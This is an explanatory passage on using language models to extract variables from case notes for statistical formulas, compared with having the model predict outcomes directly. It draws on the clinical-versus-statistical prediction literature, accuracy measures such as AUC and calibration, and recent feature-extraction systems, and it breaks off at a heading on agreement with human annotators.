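# Language models as extractors for a statistical formula, compared with direct prediction by the model

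## Who gathers the facts and what combines them

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that can read ordinary prose and answer questions about it. People use these models to predict outcomes from written case files, such as whether a patient will die in hospital, a borrower will repay a loan, or a released prisoner will offend again. In direct prediction, the model reads the file and gives the predicted outcome, score or risk itself. In extraction plus formula, the model works only as an extractor. It turns the text into variables, which are named, recorded properties of the case such as "fever: yes", and a formula combines them into the prediction. The formula can be a points score, a regression, a decision tree or any other explicit procedure.

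The method of extracting facts and combining them with a statistical formula is older than language models. Psychologists and physicians developed it from the 1950s onwards, with human experts as the extractors, during a long dispute over whether experts or formulas predict better.

### One case note, processed both ways

Suppose a doctor in an emergency department writes this (invented) note:

> Woman, 78, retired concert pianist. Cough and fever for three days, muddled since this morning. Last chemotherapy nine days ago. Breathing rate 24, blood pressure 118/70, urea 9.1. X-ray: shadow at base of right lung.

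In direct prediction, the hospital gives a language model the whole note and asks for the chance that the patient will die within 30 days. The model outputs a number, such as 25%. It can add a paragraph of reasons, but the number doesn't come from a separate calculation.

For extraction plus formula, the hospital chooses the formula first. One example is CURB-65, a pneumonia score that gives one point for each of five findings. The language model answers five questions about the note, filling in the middle column below, and the points are then added by ordinary arithmetic.

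| Variable | What the extractor records | Points |
|---|---|---|
| New confusion | yes | 1 |
| Urea (a point if above 7 mmol/L) | 9.1 | 1 |
| Breathing rate (a point if 30 or more) | 24 | 0 |
| Low blood pressure (a point if below 90 systolic, or 60 or less diastolic) | 118/70 | 0 |
| Age (a point if 65 or over) | 78 | 1 |

The total is three, which counts as severe pneumonia. The hospital turns the total into a risk by looking up what share of earlier patients with three points died within 30 days.

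The doctor wrote "muddled" and the variable is "new confusion", so the language model has to recognize that the two mean the same thing. The formula fixes in advance, for every patient, how much confusion counts relative to urea. CURB-65 has no variable for chemotherapy, so the formula ignores it, although most doctors would want to take it into account. The formula also ignores the piano career, which is irrelevant. In direct prediction, the model's input includes both details, and either can change the answer by an amount that nobody set in advance.

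### Meehl's distinction and Sawyer's cross

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, defined the two sides of the dispute in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction a person combines the information informally, in the head, while in statistical prediction a formula combines it. Recht (2025) stresses in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that Meehl took great care to separate the kind of data from the way of combining them. The data could be of any kind, including interviews and life histories, as long as the clinician and the formula had the same data.

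Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, state that "statistical" and "clinical" refer to ways of combining data, not to the source of the data. Either method can therefore use test scores or impressions. A psychiatrist who looks over a column of test scores and forms an opinion is making a clinical prediction, while a clerk who adds up the psychiatrist's impressions of a patient, each rated from 1 to 5, is making a statistical one.

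The earliest comparison Meehl found came from the Illinois parole system in the 1920s, and Recht gives its numbers. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored each prisoner 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as whether the man had held a job before, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors committed another crime, and so did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his method with two prison psychiatrists on about 1,000 men. Forecasts that a man was unlikely to violate parole were right 85% of the time for one psychiatrist, 80% for the other, and 86% for Burgess's count with a cutoff of ten favourable factors. Forecasts that a man was likely to violate were right 30%, 51% and 51% of the time, respectively. Burgess's count also produced a forecast for every man, whereas the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain".

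Later reviews found the same pattern, though it is less one-sided than its reputation suggests. Grove and colleagues gathered 136 comparisons in 2000. Formulas did better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two methods were roughly level in 48%, and clinicians did clearly better in under 6%. A formula that beats clinicians may still predict poorly. Dawes and colleagues describe a follow-up of 743 Pennsylvania parole decisions in which the interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to the parolees' behavior over the following year. The largest correlation was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using three variables from the prison file reached 0.22, which Dawes and colleagues call very modest.

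Meehl's distinction leaves open how to use things that only a person can observe. The psychologist Jack Sawyer addressed this in a 1966 review, *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical*, which classified prediction methods by both how the data were gathered and how they were combined.

| | A person combines the data | A formula combines the data |
|---|---|---|
| A person gathers the data, by interview or observation | An interviewer forms an opinion of the candidate | A formula weighs the interviewer's ratings |
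| Tests or records supply the data | A psychologist interprets a profile of test scores | A formula weighs the test scores |
| Both sources | An expert studies the file and meets the person | A formula weighs ratings and test scores together |

Sawyer sorted the published comparisons into these cells. Formulas combined the data better however the data had been collected, and they did best with both sources. Even when clinicians had interviews and the formula did not, Sawyer found no evidence favouring the clinicians. Sawyer concluded that experts were still useful because their observations carried information that tests missed, and that the best way to use those observations was to record them as ratings and enter the ratings into the formula.

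A language model that fills in variables for a formula takes the observer's place in the right-hand column of Sawyer's table. A model that predicts the outcome directly takes the place of the expert who forms an opinion, in the left-hand column.

### Einhorn's pathologists

Sawyer compared studies that differed in many ways. In 1972 the psychologist Hillel Einhorn published a better-controlled test, in which the same experts gave both the separate observations and the overall opinion on the same material.

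The experts were pathologists, who examined biopsy slides from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system that was then fatal. For each slide, they rated nine features they had themselves identified as relevant to the severity of the disease, and they also rated its overall severity. Since all 193 patients had died, Einhorn could compare both kinds of rating with how long each patient had survived.

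According to Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the correlations between the pathologists' overall ratings and survival time were all virtually zero, and some pointed in the wrong direction. The nine feature ratings did predict survival once Einhorn put them into a multiple regression, a formula that gives each variable its own weight and adds up the results. Dawes and colleagues describe the relation as modest but statistically significant, and add that Einhorn first developed the formulas and then validated them. So the pathologists had seen and recorded information that bore on survival, but their overall ratings did not reflect it.

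The result is stronger than it first looks because the pathologists could see the whole slide when they gave the overall rating, including whatever their nine ratings left out, so the formula had less information than they did. It is weaker in another respect because Einhorn fitted the regression to survival times, whereas the pathologists were rating severity and had no chance to learn from these patients how severity on the slide related to survival time. Some of the formula's advantage may come from having been fitted to the outcomes. The study shows that pathologists can make good observations and still give a useless overall rating, but it cannot show how well they would have done with the same feedback.

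*Making decisions from an interview*, a later paper on the same design, found the same result outside pathology. It used a large database of structured interviews in which interviewers had rated candidates on several dimensions and also given a global judgement. Combining the separate ratings mechanically did better than the global judgement.

Dawes concluded that experts are generally good at knowing what to look for and at coding it, but poor at combining the information. A chess grandmaster considers no more moves than a lesser expert does, but knows which ones to look at. Combining information is hard partly because it comes in different units. One applicant to graduate school has an entrance test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Few people on an admissions committee know how widely each number varies among applicants or how well each predicts success,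 and without that knowledge they can't sensibly weigh one against the other. A regression computes the weights from data on past students. Often even the regression is unnecessary, since a formula that weights all its variables equally can still beat the committee.

Dawes's condition for simple additive formulas to do well is that a higher value on a variable points towards the same outcome whatever the other variables are. Experts can usually code their observations so that this holds, which is another reason the choice and coding of variables matter so much.

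It is hard to say exactly where coding stops and combining starts. Dawes and colleagues ask whether a "gestalt characteristic", an impression of the slide as a whole, should count as an input to the formula or as clinical combination. They note that nearly every input to a formula has already passed through somebody's judgement, so the second answer is less obvious than it may seem. Inputs extracted by a language model also involve different amounts of judgement. The model can copy "Urea: 9.1", but it has to do some interpretation to record "new confusion: yes" and much more to record "looks seriously ill: yes". An overall rating, such as "risk of death, 1 to 100", is a complete direct prediction, even if a builder then enters it into the formula as one of several variables.

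### Checklists, Bayes' theorem and Pathfinder

Physicians had meanwhile begun to build working systems on the same plan. Heinrich (1971), in *Expert Opinion About Uncertainty*, reviewed a decade of them. Homer Warner and colleagues reported a typical one in 1964. Physicians examined patients with congenital heart disease, marked each symptom on a checklist as present, absent or uncertain, and then made their own diagnosis. A computer produced a separate diagnosis from the same checklist, using a stored table of 53 symptoms and 35 diseases.

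The computer used Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities using new evidence. Suppose disease A is twice as common as disease B, and a certain heart murmur occurs in 10% of patients with A and 60% of patients with B. Before anyone listens to the heart, the odds are 2 to 1 for A. The murmur is six times as likely with B, so hearing it changes the odds to 2 to 6, which gives B a probability of 75%. The computer repeated this step for every symptom on the list.

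On average its diagnoses were better than the physicians'. The physicians improved during the study, which Warner's group attributed to practice in preparing the checklists and to seeing the computer's answers. Results elsewhere were mixed. Robert Bruce built a table for valvular heart disease from 170 patients, and it gave the right diagnosis for 97% of those patients but only 45% of 119 new ones. Drops in accuracy like this are why Meehl's ground rules also required a fair test of the formula, normally on cases not used to build it.

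Heinrich also describes a design by the psychologist Ward Edwards in which people judged each item of evidence separately and a computer combined their judgments. In a test with simulated military intelligence, people estimated how much more likely each report would be if war were coming than if peace would hold, and the computer multiplied the estimates. This method reached the appropriate conclusion sooner than people who estimated the overall odds themselves. Participants performed worse when Edwards showed them the running total, possibly because they drifted from judging the report to judging whether war was coming. Asking a single reader for both the separate judgments and the overall conclusion carries a similar risk.

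Pathfinder, which researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began in 1983, extended this line of work to a much larger problem, helping pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. To show why pathologists needed help, *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) cites a study of almost 9,000 lymphomas in which specialists had to change the general pathologists' diagnosis in up to 65% of cases for certain diseases. Pathfinder covers more than 60 diseases and more than 130 features, and contains over 14,000 probabilities. Most of these had to come from an expert's judgement because nobody had the data to calculate them.

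In a typical consultation, the pathologist looks through the microscope and reports that follicles, small round clusters of cells, fill more than 90% of the section. Pathfinder lists the possible diseases with their revised probabilities. The pathologist adds that the follicles lie back to back and show prominent polarity, then asks what to look for next. Pathfinder works out which observation would narrow the list most for its cost and recommends checking for monocytoid cells, a type of white blood cell. The pathologist finds them prominent. With four features entered, only the early phase of AIDS remains on the list.

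Heckerman and colleagues distinguish two ways a pathologist can reach a wrong diagnosis. The pathologist can miss or misrecognise a feature, or can recognise every feature but combine them badly, which is easy to do with so many features and diseases and such uncertain links between them. Most of the work on Pathfinder went into combining the evidence. If the pathologist misjudges the area that the follicles fill, the program will calculate precise probabilities from that incorrect observation.

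The separation matters because misreading features and combining them badly need different tests and different repairs. A reviewer can find misread features by checking the reported features against a better reading of the same slide, and can find bad combination by starting with features known to be right and checking the resulting diagnosis. Both tests remain possible in extraction plus formula, with the language model's variables in place of the pathologist's reports. Direct prediction yields only the final answer, and when that answer is wrong, the reviewer cannot tell from it whether the model misread the note or weighed it badly.

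*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* compares two versions of the program. The simple version assumed that all observations are independent of one another once the disease is known. This is false, because features that arise from the same process tend to occur together, and the simple version counted them as separate pieces of evidence. The fuller version used a belief network, a probability model that records which observations go together. The improvement was worth the extra work, and the fuller version's diagnoses were at least as accurate as those of the Pathfinder expert. If much of the program's knowledge came from that expert, the program added consistent arithmetic. Psychologists had similarly noticed that formulas imitating a judge's past decisions often predict better than the judge.

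### Why formulas win on average

Seventy years of results have favored formulas over experts. Recht attributes this to the agreed way of scoring predictions, not to the psychology of experts.

The argument starts by sorting past cases into groups with identical variables. Take the patients with three CURB-65 points, and suppose that a fraction q of them died. A method that works from the points alone has to give all of them the same predicted risk, p. Now choose a way of scoring predictions. The Brier score is a common one: the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, where death counts as 1 and survival as 0, so that lower is better. The average score in the group is

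q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which rearranges to

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term does not depend on the prediction. The second is zero when p equals q and grows as p moves away from it. The best prediction for everyone in the group is therefore the group's death rate. If 8 of 40 such patients died, predicting 20% for each gives an average score of 0.16. A doctor who says 10% for half of them and 30% for the other half, when the halves don't really differ, averages 0.17. Recht shows that the same reasoning holds for other scoring rules. Once the judges of a contest have fixed the score and decided to average it, the optimal prediction depends only on the rates, which Recht calls "metrical determinism".

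The conclusion depends on several conditions, which Recht together calls "a rigged game". The question must have a small set of possible answers, the clinician and the formula must work from the same machine-readable data, and future cases must resemble past ones. Performance must also be judged on average, so a clinician gets no special credit for spotting a rare, decisive fact about one case.

The argument shows that the best prediction is a rate, but not that a given formula estimates that rate well. Recht lists the ways in which formulas fail: too few variables, too many variables, missing data, and a population that has changed since the last count.

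Language models make it easier to meet the condition that data be machine-readable. In Meehl's day a person had to watch the patient or read the file and record the findings in a form that a formula could use. As late as 1986, Meehl remarked that machines could barely recognise printed characters. Recht observes that language models can now process electronic health records, and that the definition of machine-readable "is growing larger every day". A person once had to code a note such as "muddled since this morning" before a formula could use it, but a language model can now code that note and a hundred thousand others.

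The same change also complicates the old comparison, because a machine can now make direct predictions too. Meehl's clinical judgement was whatever a specialist did informally in their head, and a mechanical rule was any well-defined procedure that a computer can carry out. Taken literally, that definition of a mechanical rule includes a language model that reads a note and prints "25%". Decades of evidence against human intuition therefore do not count directly against the model. They do give a reason to suspect that a reader who weighs everything at once will weigh it badly, but this needs to be tested on language models themselves.

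Recht's sorting into groups also shows what each design gives up. Five yes-or-no variables make 32 possible groups, so 1,000 past patients give an average of about 31 per group, enough in many groups for a rough death rate. No two case notes are alike, so sorting by full text puts each patient in a separate group, and one patient is too few to estimate a rate. But the full text contains everything in the five variables and more, including the chemotherapy. Someone who knew the true death rate for every possible note would predict at least as well on average from the notes as from the points. Extraction discards some of this information to get rates that a person can count. Direct prediction keeps it but replaces the counting with whatever the language model learned in training, and theory does not settle which loss is larger.

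### Measures of accuracy

Comparing the two designs requires agreed measures, and papers in this field use half a dozen. A small example illustrates most of them. Suppose 100 patients come in with pneumonia and 20 of them die. A prediction method flags 25 patients as high-risk, of whom 15 die and 10 survive. Of the 75 it does not flag, 5 die and 70 survive.

| Measure | What it is | In the example |
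|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all cases that the method gets right | (15 + 70) / 100 = 85% |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Share of those who died whom the method flagged | 15 / 20 = 75% |
| Specificity | Share of survivors whom the method did not flag | 70 / 80 = 87.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of sensitivity and specificity | (75% + 87.5%) / 2 = 81.25% |
| Precision | Share of the flagged who died | 15 / 25 = 60% |
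| F1 | Twice the product of precision and sensitivity, divided by their sum | (2 × 0.60 × 0.75) / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67 |

Accuracy is misleading when the outcome is rare. A method that never flags anybody is right about the 80 survivors, so its accuracy is 80%, only five points below that of the method in the table. Its sensitivity is zero and its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Its F1 is also zero, because it flags none of the patients who die. But F1 ignores the 70 survivors whom the method in the table correctly left unflagged. For the same sensitivity and specificity, F1 also falls as the outcome gets rarer, so scores from different groups of patients are hard to compare.

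All of these measures need a yes-or-no answer. When a method gives a risk, somebody has to choose a cut-off, and a lower cut-off raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. AUC, the area under the curve that plots this trade-off, does not require a cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had received a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Suppose two patients who died had risks of 70% and 30%, and three survivors had risks of 40%, 20% and 10%. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs. The patient who died has the higher risk in every pair except 30% and 40%, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

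AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely those risks match actual death rates. If a method is well calibrated, about 10 of every 50 patients given a risk of 20% will die. If 20 die, the predicted risk was half the actual rate. Halving every risk in the five-patient example would leave the AUC at 0.83, but a hospital that gave intensive care to everyone with a predicted risk above 30% would then treat one of those patients instead of two.

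## Choosing the variables and having the model extract them

CURB-65 comes with a list of five variables, but for most predictions nobody has published such a list. The builder has to decide what to ask about each case and how much interpretation each answer may involve before a language model can start filling in values.

### How much interpretation to allow

The emergency doctor's pneumonia note could supply variables of very different kinds.

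| Kind of variable | Example from the note | How a reviewer checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated fact | Urea: 9.1 | Find the number in the note |
| Inference | Weakened immune system: yes | Find "last chemotherapy nine days ago" and judge whether the conclusion follows |
| Graded impression | How ill the patient seems, from 1 to 10: 7 | Rate the same note independently and compare |

Language models copy stated facts reliably. The review *AI-driven precision diagnosis and treatment of prostate cancer* describes a test in which five models turned free-text prostate scan reports into tables. Average accuracy was generally above 96%, and all five models got every prostate volume and dimension right, but scores varied by about 5% with the physician's writing style.

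Some facts are in the text but not in the form the formula needs. In *Agent-Based Feature Generation from Clinical Notes for Outcome Prediction*, Wang, Vallon and colleagues (2025) wanted the percentage of each prostate biopsy sample that was cancerous. Some reports gave only the length of the cancer in one place and the length of the whole sample in another, sometimes mixing centimetres and millimetres, so a person or program had to find both lengths and divide the first by the second.

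An inferred variable can combine facts that are each too rare to be useful. Suppose that among 1,000 past pneumonia patients, 15 had recent chemotherapy, 10 had an organ transplant and 25 took high-dose steroids. A regression can't estimate a reliable weight from 10 or 15 patients, but it has a better chance with all 50 grouped under "weakened immune system". The drawback is that two careful reviewers may disagree about whether a low dose of steroids counts.

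In *CHiLL*, McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023) had a language model check hospital records for ten common diagnoses and make two broad inferences, whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening. Adding the two inferences improved predictions of readmission, death in hospital and disease category, by varying amounts.

Graded impressions can also record something that no single phrase in the text expresses. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (Barlier and Skrlj, 2026), one variable is a five-step grade of how closely a book reviewer seems to have inspected the book, from a glance to a systematic inspection. It was among the four most influential variables for predicting whether readers would find the review helpful. But someone who doubts a grade of "close inspection" can't settle the question by looking up a single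 sentence in the review.

In the extreme case, a question restates the outcome. McInerney and colleagues give the example of predicting death by asking "Is the patient at risk of death?" The answer will probably correlate well with the outcome, but it is an overall rating, and so a direct prediction. They recommend asking about things that are related to the outcome but distinct from it, and that somebody can verify in the record, such as whether the patient has an enlarged heart.

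A builder can often leave an inference to a written rule instead of the model. For example, the model records "chemotherapy in the past 30 days: yes", and the rule turns that into "weakened immune system: yes". Wang and colleagues had the model extract individual Gleason scores, which grade how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope, and used ordinary code to find the highest. If the rule is wrong, the builder can change one line of code and recalculate every case without having the model read the files again.

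### Experts, agents and searches

The people who already make the judgement are the obvious ones to choose the variables. For CHiLL, a radiologist wrote 105 yes-or-no questions for sorting chest X-ray reports into 12 categories, such as "Does this patient have an enlarged heart?" Flan-T5, an open model small enough to run on one graphics card, answered the questions, and a logistic regression combined the answers.

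McInerney and colleagues recorded each answer as a probability rather than a plain yes or no. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next, so they divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "yes" gets 0.30 and "no" gets 0.10, the variable is 0.75. Recording yes-or-no answers instead lowered the AUC by 0.02 to 0.09, depending on the task, because it treated an uncertain yes the same as a confident one.

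The regression on extracted answers predicted readmission and X-ray categories better than Flan-T5 did directly, disease categories about equally well, and deaths slightly worse. However, only the regression had past cases to learn from. A regression on the frequencies of 30,000 words did better than the one on extracted answers. For the X-rays, this was partly because the reports often named the category outright.

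Unlike the word counts, the extracted variables gave the regression a short list of weights that a radiologist could read. Most of the weights made medical sense. An odd one concerned atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. Air trapped around the lung can cause it, yet in the regression a sign of trapped air counted as evidence against it. McInerney and colleagues suspect that this weight reflects reporting habits, because radiologists who find trapped air, which can be an emergency, often don't go on to report the atelectasis.

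While marking up 50 reports by hand to check the answers, the radiologist also noticed many useful features that the 105 questions had missed. Experts know what to look for, as Dawes argued, but they may not think of all of it in advance. Their time is also expensive, and Wang's team of oncologists and data scientists at Stanford spent about a year defining variables for prostate cancer and extracting them by hand for 147 patients.

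The team then built SNOW, a chain of language-model agents that tries to reproduce that work. (An agent here is a language model with one assigned task.) It proceeds in these steps:

1. A discovery agent reads the notes and proposes variables that might bear on the outcome, with instructions for extracting each one.
2. An extraction agent fills in the values, note by note.
3. A validation agent compares a sample of values with the notes. It can accept the variable, drop it, rewrite the instructions and order a new extraction, or send the values for cleaning.
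4. Variables that needed rework return to the validation agent until it accepts or drops them.
5. Another agent writes code for summary variables, such as the highest value across all biopsy sites.

The task was to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. A logistic regression using only basic data, such as age and blood tests, had an AUC of 0.69. Adding variables that a language model extracted under the clinicians' instructions raised it to 0.73. SNOW's variables gave 0.76 and the hand-made ones 0.77. Wang and colleagues also tried 14 ways of converting the notes directly into long lists of numbers with no individual meaning, and none improved on the basic data.

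These figures are less reliable than they look, because the cancer returned in only 11 of the 147 patients. Wang and colleagues repeatedly fitted the regression to two-thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest, so each test group contained about four recurrences. Moving one of those patients up or down the ranking changes the AUC noticeably. In a later analysis, SNOW scored slightly higher than the hand-made variables, 0.767 against 0.762. The study supports the claim that SNOW's variables are useful, but doesn't establish whether they are better or worse than the clinicians'.

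The later work also tested SNOW on a much larger group, 2,084 patients with a form of heart failure in which the heart pumps normally but fills poorly. Without any tuning for the new disease, SNOW's variables gave an AUC of 0.85 for death within 30 days and 0.76 for death within a year, better than basic data or the meaningless lists of numbers. The test had no hand-made variables for comparison because there were too many patients to review manually. For the prostate patients, SNOW took 12 hours, including five hours of supervision by a clinician, about one forty-eighth of the expert effort the manual method required.

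SNOW's validation agent judges whether the values match the notes, not whether they help the prediction. Barlier and Skrlj use the formula to judge whether variables help the prediction. AUC depends on how many pairs of cases the formula ranks correctly, so each pair in the wrong order is a specific error that a new variable might fix.

One task was to predict which projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would reach their funding goal, from the project's title and some basic data. The formula gave a successful "Smart Herb Garden" project a 35% chance and a failed one called "Revolutionary concept changes everything" 62%. The program prompts GPT-5.4, a large language model, with such pairs to propose variables that would separate them. The prompt also includes pairs that the formula already ranks correctly, so that the model doesn't propose the same information again. GPT-5.4 returns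 about 90 variable definitions, a cheaper model fills in the values for every title, and a selection procedure keeps up to ten variables that improve the AUC most. The next round starts from the updated formula's errors.

| Variables given to the formula | Kickstarter projects | Amazon book reviews | Stack Overflow questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data only | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.854 |
| Basic data and ten extracted variables | 0.764 | 0.837 | 0.932 |
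| Basic data and a numerical encoding of the text | 0.757 | 0.820 | 0.951 |
| All of these, plus word frequencies | 0.769 | 0.851 | 0.970 |

Ten readable variables beat the opaque encoding on two of the three tasks. Adding the other representations of the text improved every result (last row), so the ten variables still missed some useful information.

Showing the model its errors mostly saved time. When Barlier and Skrlj ran the same search without showing GPT-5.4 any errors, 15 rounds produced nearly the same improvement. The version with feedback reached that level after three rounds for book reviews, four for Kickstarter and nine for Stack Overflow. A search like this tries over a thousand variables and keeps ten, so some will look good by luck. The final test should therefore use cases that played no part in the search.

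An error-driven search keeps any variable that separates the outcomes, whether or not anyone would defend using it. For Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, the most influential variable was the spelling and capitalization of the title. That may be a fair sign of a carefully written question, but in a loan application the same variable could stand in for schooling or native language. The search could also pick up hindsight leakage, meaning information that would not exist when the prediction is needed. For example, if the files include notes written after treatment, "started a second course of therapy" will predict recurrence very well but be useless. Wang's clinicians avoided this by reading only notes from before treatment. Someone needs to check the final list of variables for both problems.

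### Finding variables by comparing cases

Barlier and Skrlj had between 60,000 and 80,000 cases with known outcomes for each task. A builder with few or none could ask a language model what distinguishes the files. Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, show the model two files at a time and ask how they differ and which has more of each quality, because they argue that a model given a large batch at once will overlook things. They then call the model again to group differently worded answers into shared variables. They use the comparisons to score each file on each variable, much as chess ratings are calculated from match results.

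Their statistical model has to allow for the language model's habits. Let Δ be the difference between two files' scores on some variable, say technical experience. The chance that the language model mentions technical experience at all is

σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γ)

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and γ measures how readily the model brings the variable up. The log(2 cosh Δ) term grows with the size of the gap, whichever file is ahead. If the model does mention technical experience, the chance that it names the file it read first as stronger is

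σ(Δ + β)

where β is its bias towards whichever file comes first. Take γ = −2 and β = 0. For two equally experienced applicants, the model mentions experience 21% of the time and favours each applicant equally often. When the first applicant is ahead by 2, it mentions experience 50% of the time, and 88% of those mentions favour the first applicant. Silence therefore counts as weak evidence that two files are similar. A final check discards variables whose scores are mostly noise.

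Arnaudo and colleagues tested this on 200 artificial cover letters for a software security job, in which they had planted 16 relevant qualities such as years of experience and open-source work. Pairwise comparison recovered all 16, while a direct request to GPT-5.4 that included all the letters recovered 13. The pairwise method cost $3.45 and the direct request $0.26. Spending $3.42 on repeated scoring of the directly requested variables did not recover the other three qualities, because it only measured more carefully the variables already on the list.

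The planted qualities were almost unrelated to each other, which makes them easier to tell apart than the interrelated properties of real people. A second test used real arguments from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The task was to identify which of two replies had changed the poster's mind.

| Method | Number of variables | Correct, where guessing gives 50% |
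|---|---|---|
| Earlier hand-designed variables | 3,205 | 63.8% |
| Pairwise discovery, after discarding noisy variables | 16 | 62.1% |
| Variables GPT-5.4 proposed without seeing any arguments | 16 | 61.3% |
| Variables GPT-5.4 proposed after reading a sample | 42 | 59.9% |
| Length of the reply | 1 | 59.3% |

The margin of error is more than three percentage points, so these results hardly separate the methods. Sixteen variables from pairwise discovery did about as well as thousands designed by hand, and a formula with so few variables is far easier to read. Sixteen variables that GPT-5.4 proposed from a short description of the task also did about as well. Because that list takes little work to produce, it would be reasonable to start with it, have an expert correct it, and use a longer search only if it improves predictions on held-back cases.

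### The schema and what silence means

Once the list is settled, the builder writes it down as a schema, which gives each variable a name, a definition and a set of permitted values. Here is part of a schema for the pneumonia note, filled in:

| Variable | Permitted values | Recorded | Supporting words |
|---|---|---|---|
| New confusion | present, absent, not mentioned | present | "muddled since this morning" |
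| Urea (mmol/L) | a number from 0.5 to 100, or not mentioned | 9.1 | "urea 9.1" |
| Chemotherapy in past 30 days | yes, no, not mentioned | yes | "Last chemotherapy nine days ago" |
| Chest pain | present, absent, not mentioned | not mentioned | none |

The definitions should settle the cases people would disagree about. For example, the definition of "new confusion" might include long-standing dementia only if it has become worse during this illness. Without that condition, the extractor will treat dementia inconsistently across notes.

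If a clinical note doesn't mention chest pain, the patient may have had none, or the doctor may have forgotten to ask, or asked and left out the answer. A note that says "no chest pain" rules it out, so the schema needs "absent" and "not mentioned" as separate values. CHiLL's questions allowed only yes or no, so a symptom the note didn't mention had to be coded as one of the two or as a value in between.

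How to handle a missing value depends on the formula. If the doctor had left out the urea result, the patient would have two CURB-65 points from confusion and age, and the true total could be two or three. The program should report both possibilities or ask for the test. Recording the missing result as zero points would put the patient in the lower of the two possible risk groups without flagging that the result was missing.

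A regression needs a number for every variable in every case. Wang and colleagues filled each gap with the average of the known values, and found that two more elaborate methods made little difference. Filling in the average hides which values were missing, so a builder can add a yes-or-no variable for whether, say, urea was measured. Decision trees and boosted trees can treat "not mentioned" as a separate category. One of Barlier and Skrlj's Kickstarter variables has separate values for a title with no clear main noun and for a title the extractor can't classify.

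Keeping "not mentioned" as a category often improves predictions, because doctors order fewer tests for patients who look well. It also makes the formula depend on local testing and note-taking habits. If the hospital starts testing everyone's urea, or introduces a form with a field for chest pain, "not mentioned" will mean something different and the old weights will be wrong.

### Running and checking the extraction

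The builder can require the extractor to copy the words that support each value. A simple program can then catch invented quotations by checking that the words occur in the file. The quotation also lets a reviewer find the passage in seconds, though the reviewer still has to judge whether it supports the value. No quotation can support a value of "not mentioned", so the only way to find overlooked facts is to read some complete files. *Tracing the Heart* (2026) describes a heart-failure system that links every variable to its source in the record and checks those links automatically. Its evaluation used 500 dummy patients, so the AUC gains it reports are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a hospital.

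The extractor can answer all the questions in one call or each in a separate call. Separate calls take more computation, since the model has to read the whole file each time, but they reduce the risk that one answer influences the next. Psychologists call a version of this the halo effect, in which an overall impression of a case affects the ratings of its separate properties. Either way, the request should leave out the outcome, to avoid the kind of drift that Edwards's experiment suggested.

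Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, compared six ways of asking a model for data. One was a branching questionnaire, in which the model answers a series of smaller questions and earlier answers determine which come next. It performed best in 37 of 105 combinations of model and task, more often than any other method. In those 37, it scored on average about 13% higher than a single request without examples. A single request with three worked examples performed best in 28 combinations and took 4.5 seconds per report, compared with 38 seconds for the questionnaire. Earlier answers stayed in the model's memory throughout the questionnaire, so this experiment does not show how well fully independent calls would perform.

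Ordinary code can then look for impossible values. A breathing rate of 240 is probably a typing or reading error, and a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic one suggests that the extractor swapped them. ClaMPAPP, a system for predicting appendicitis, includes such range checks. These checks can't catch a wrong but plausible value, such as a urea result from last year's admission.

When an answer fails a check, the program can send it back to the model for correction. An early system that did this was TEMED-LLM, described in *Interpretable Medical Diagnostics with Structured Data Extraction by Large Language Models* (Bisercic, Nikolic and colleagues, 2023). Its prompt listed the variables and their types, gave one worked example, and explained how to reason from the text to each variable's value. A program then checked the output's format and types. It fixed small errors itself, such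 as the wrong quotation marks, and returned anything else to the model with a description of the error.

| Share of values extracted correctly | Instructions only | With reasoning guidance | With guidance and correction loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 57% | 91% | 98% |
| Treatment records | 89% | 95% | 96% |
| Hepatitis reports | 88% | 92% | 99% |
| Stroke reports | 73% | 87% | 92% |
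| Psychologists' notes | 71% | 78% | 84% |

On four of the five sets, the reasoning guidance improved extraction at least as much as the loop did, and for the heart records it accounted for most of the improvement. Those records often gave the information without using the variable's name, so with instructions alone the model reported values as missing when they were present. Only 37% of the values it reported as missing were actually missing. Guidance raised that share to 83%, and the loop raised it further to 97%.

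The loop returned between 3% and 14% of records to the model. It checked only format, so a well-formatted wrong answer passed. Current language models make far fewer formatting errors, and many can be restricted to output that fits a schema, so a loop today is more useful for catching out-of-range values and missing quotations. The tests were also fairly easy. For the last three sets in the table, clinicians had written the texts from existing tables, so each text was built around the values the model had to find. Accuracy was lowest for the psychologists' notes, which were the least structured.

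### Agreement with human annotators

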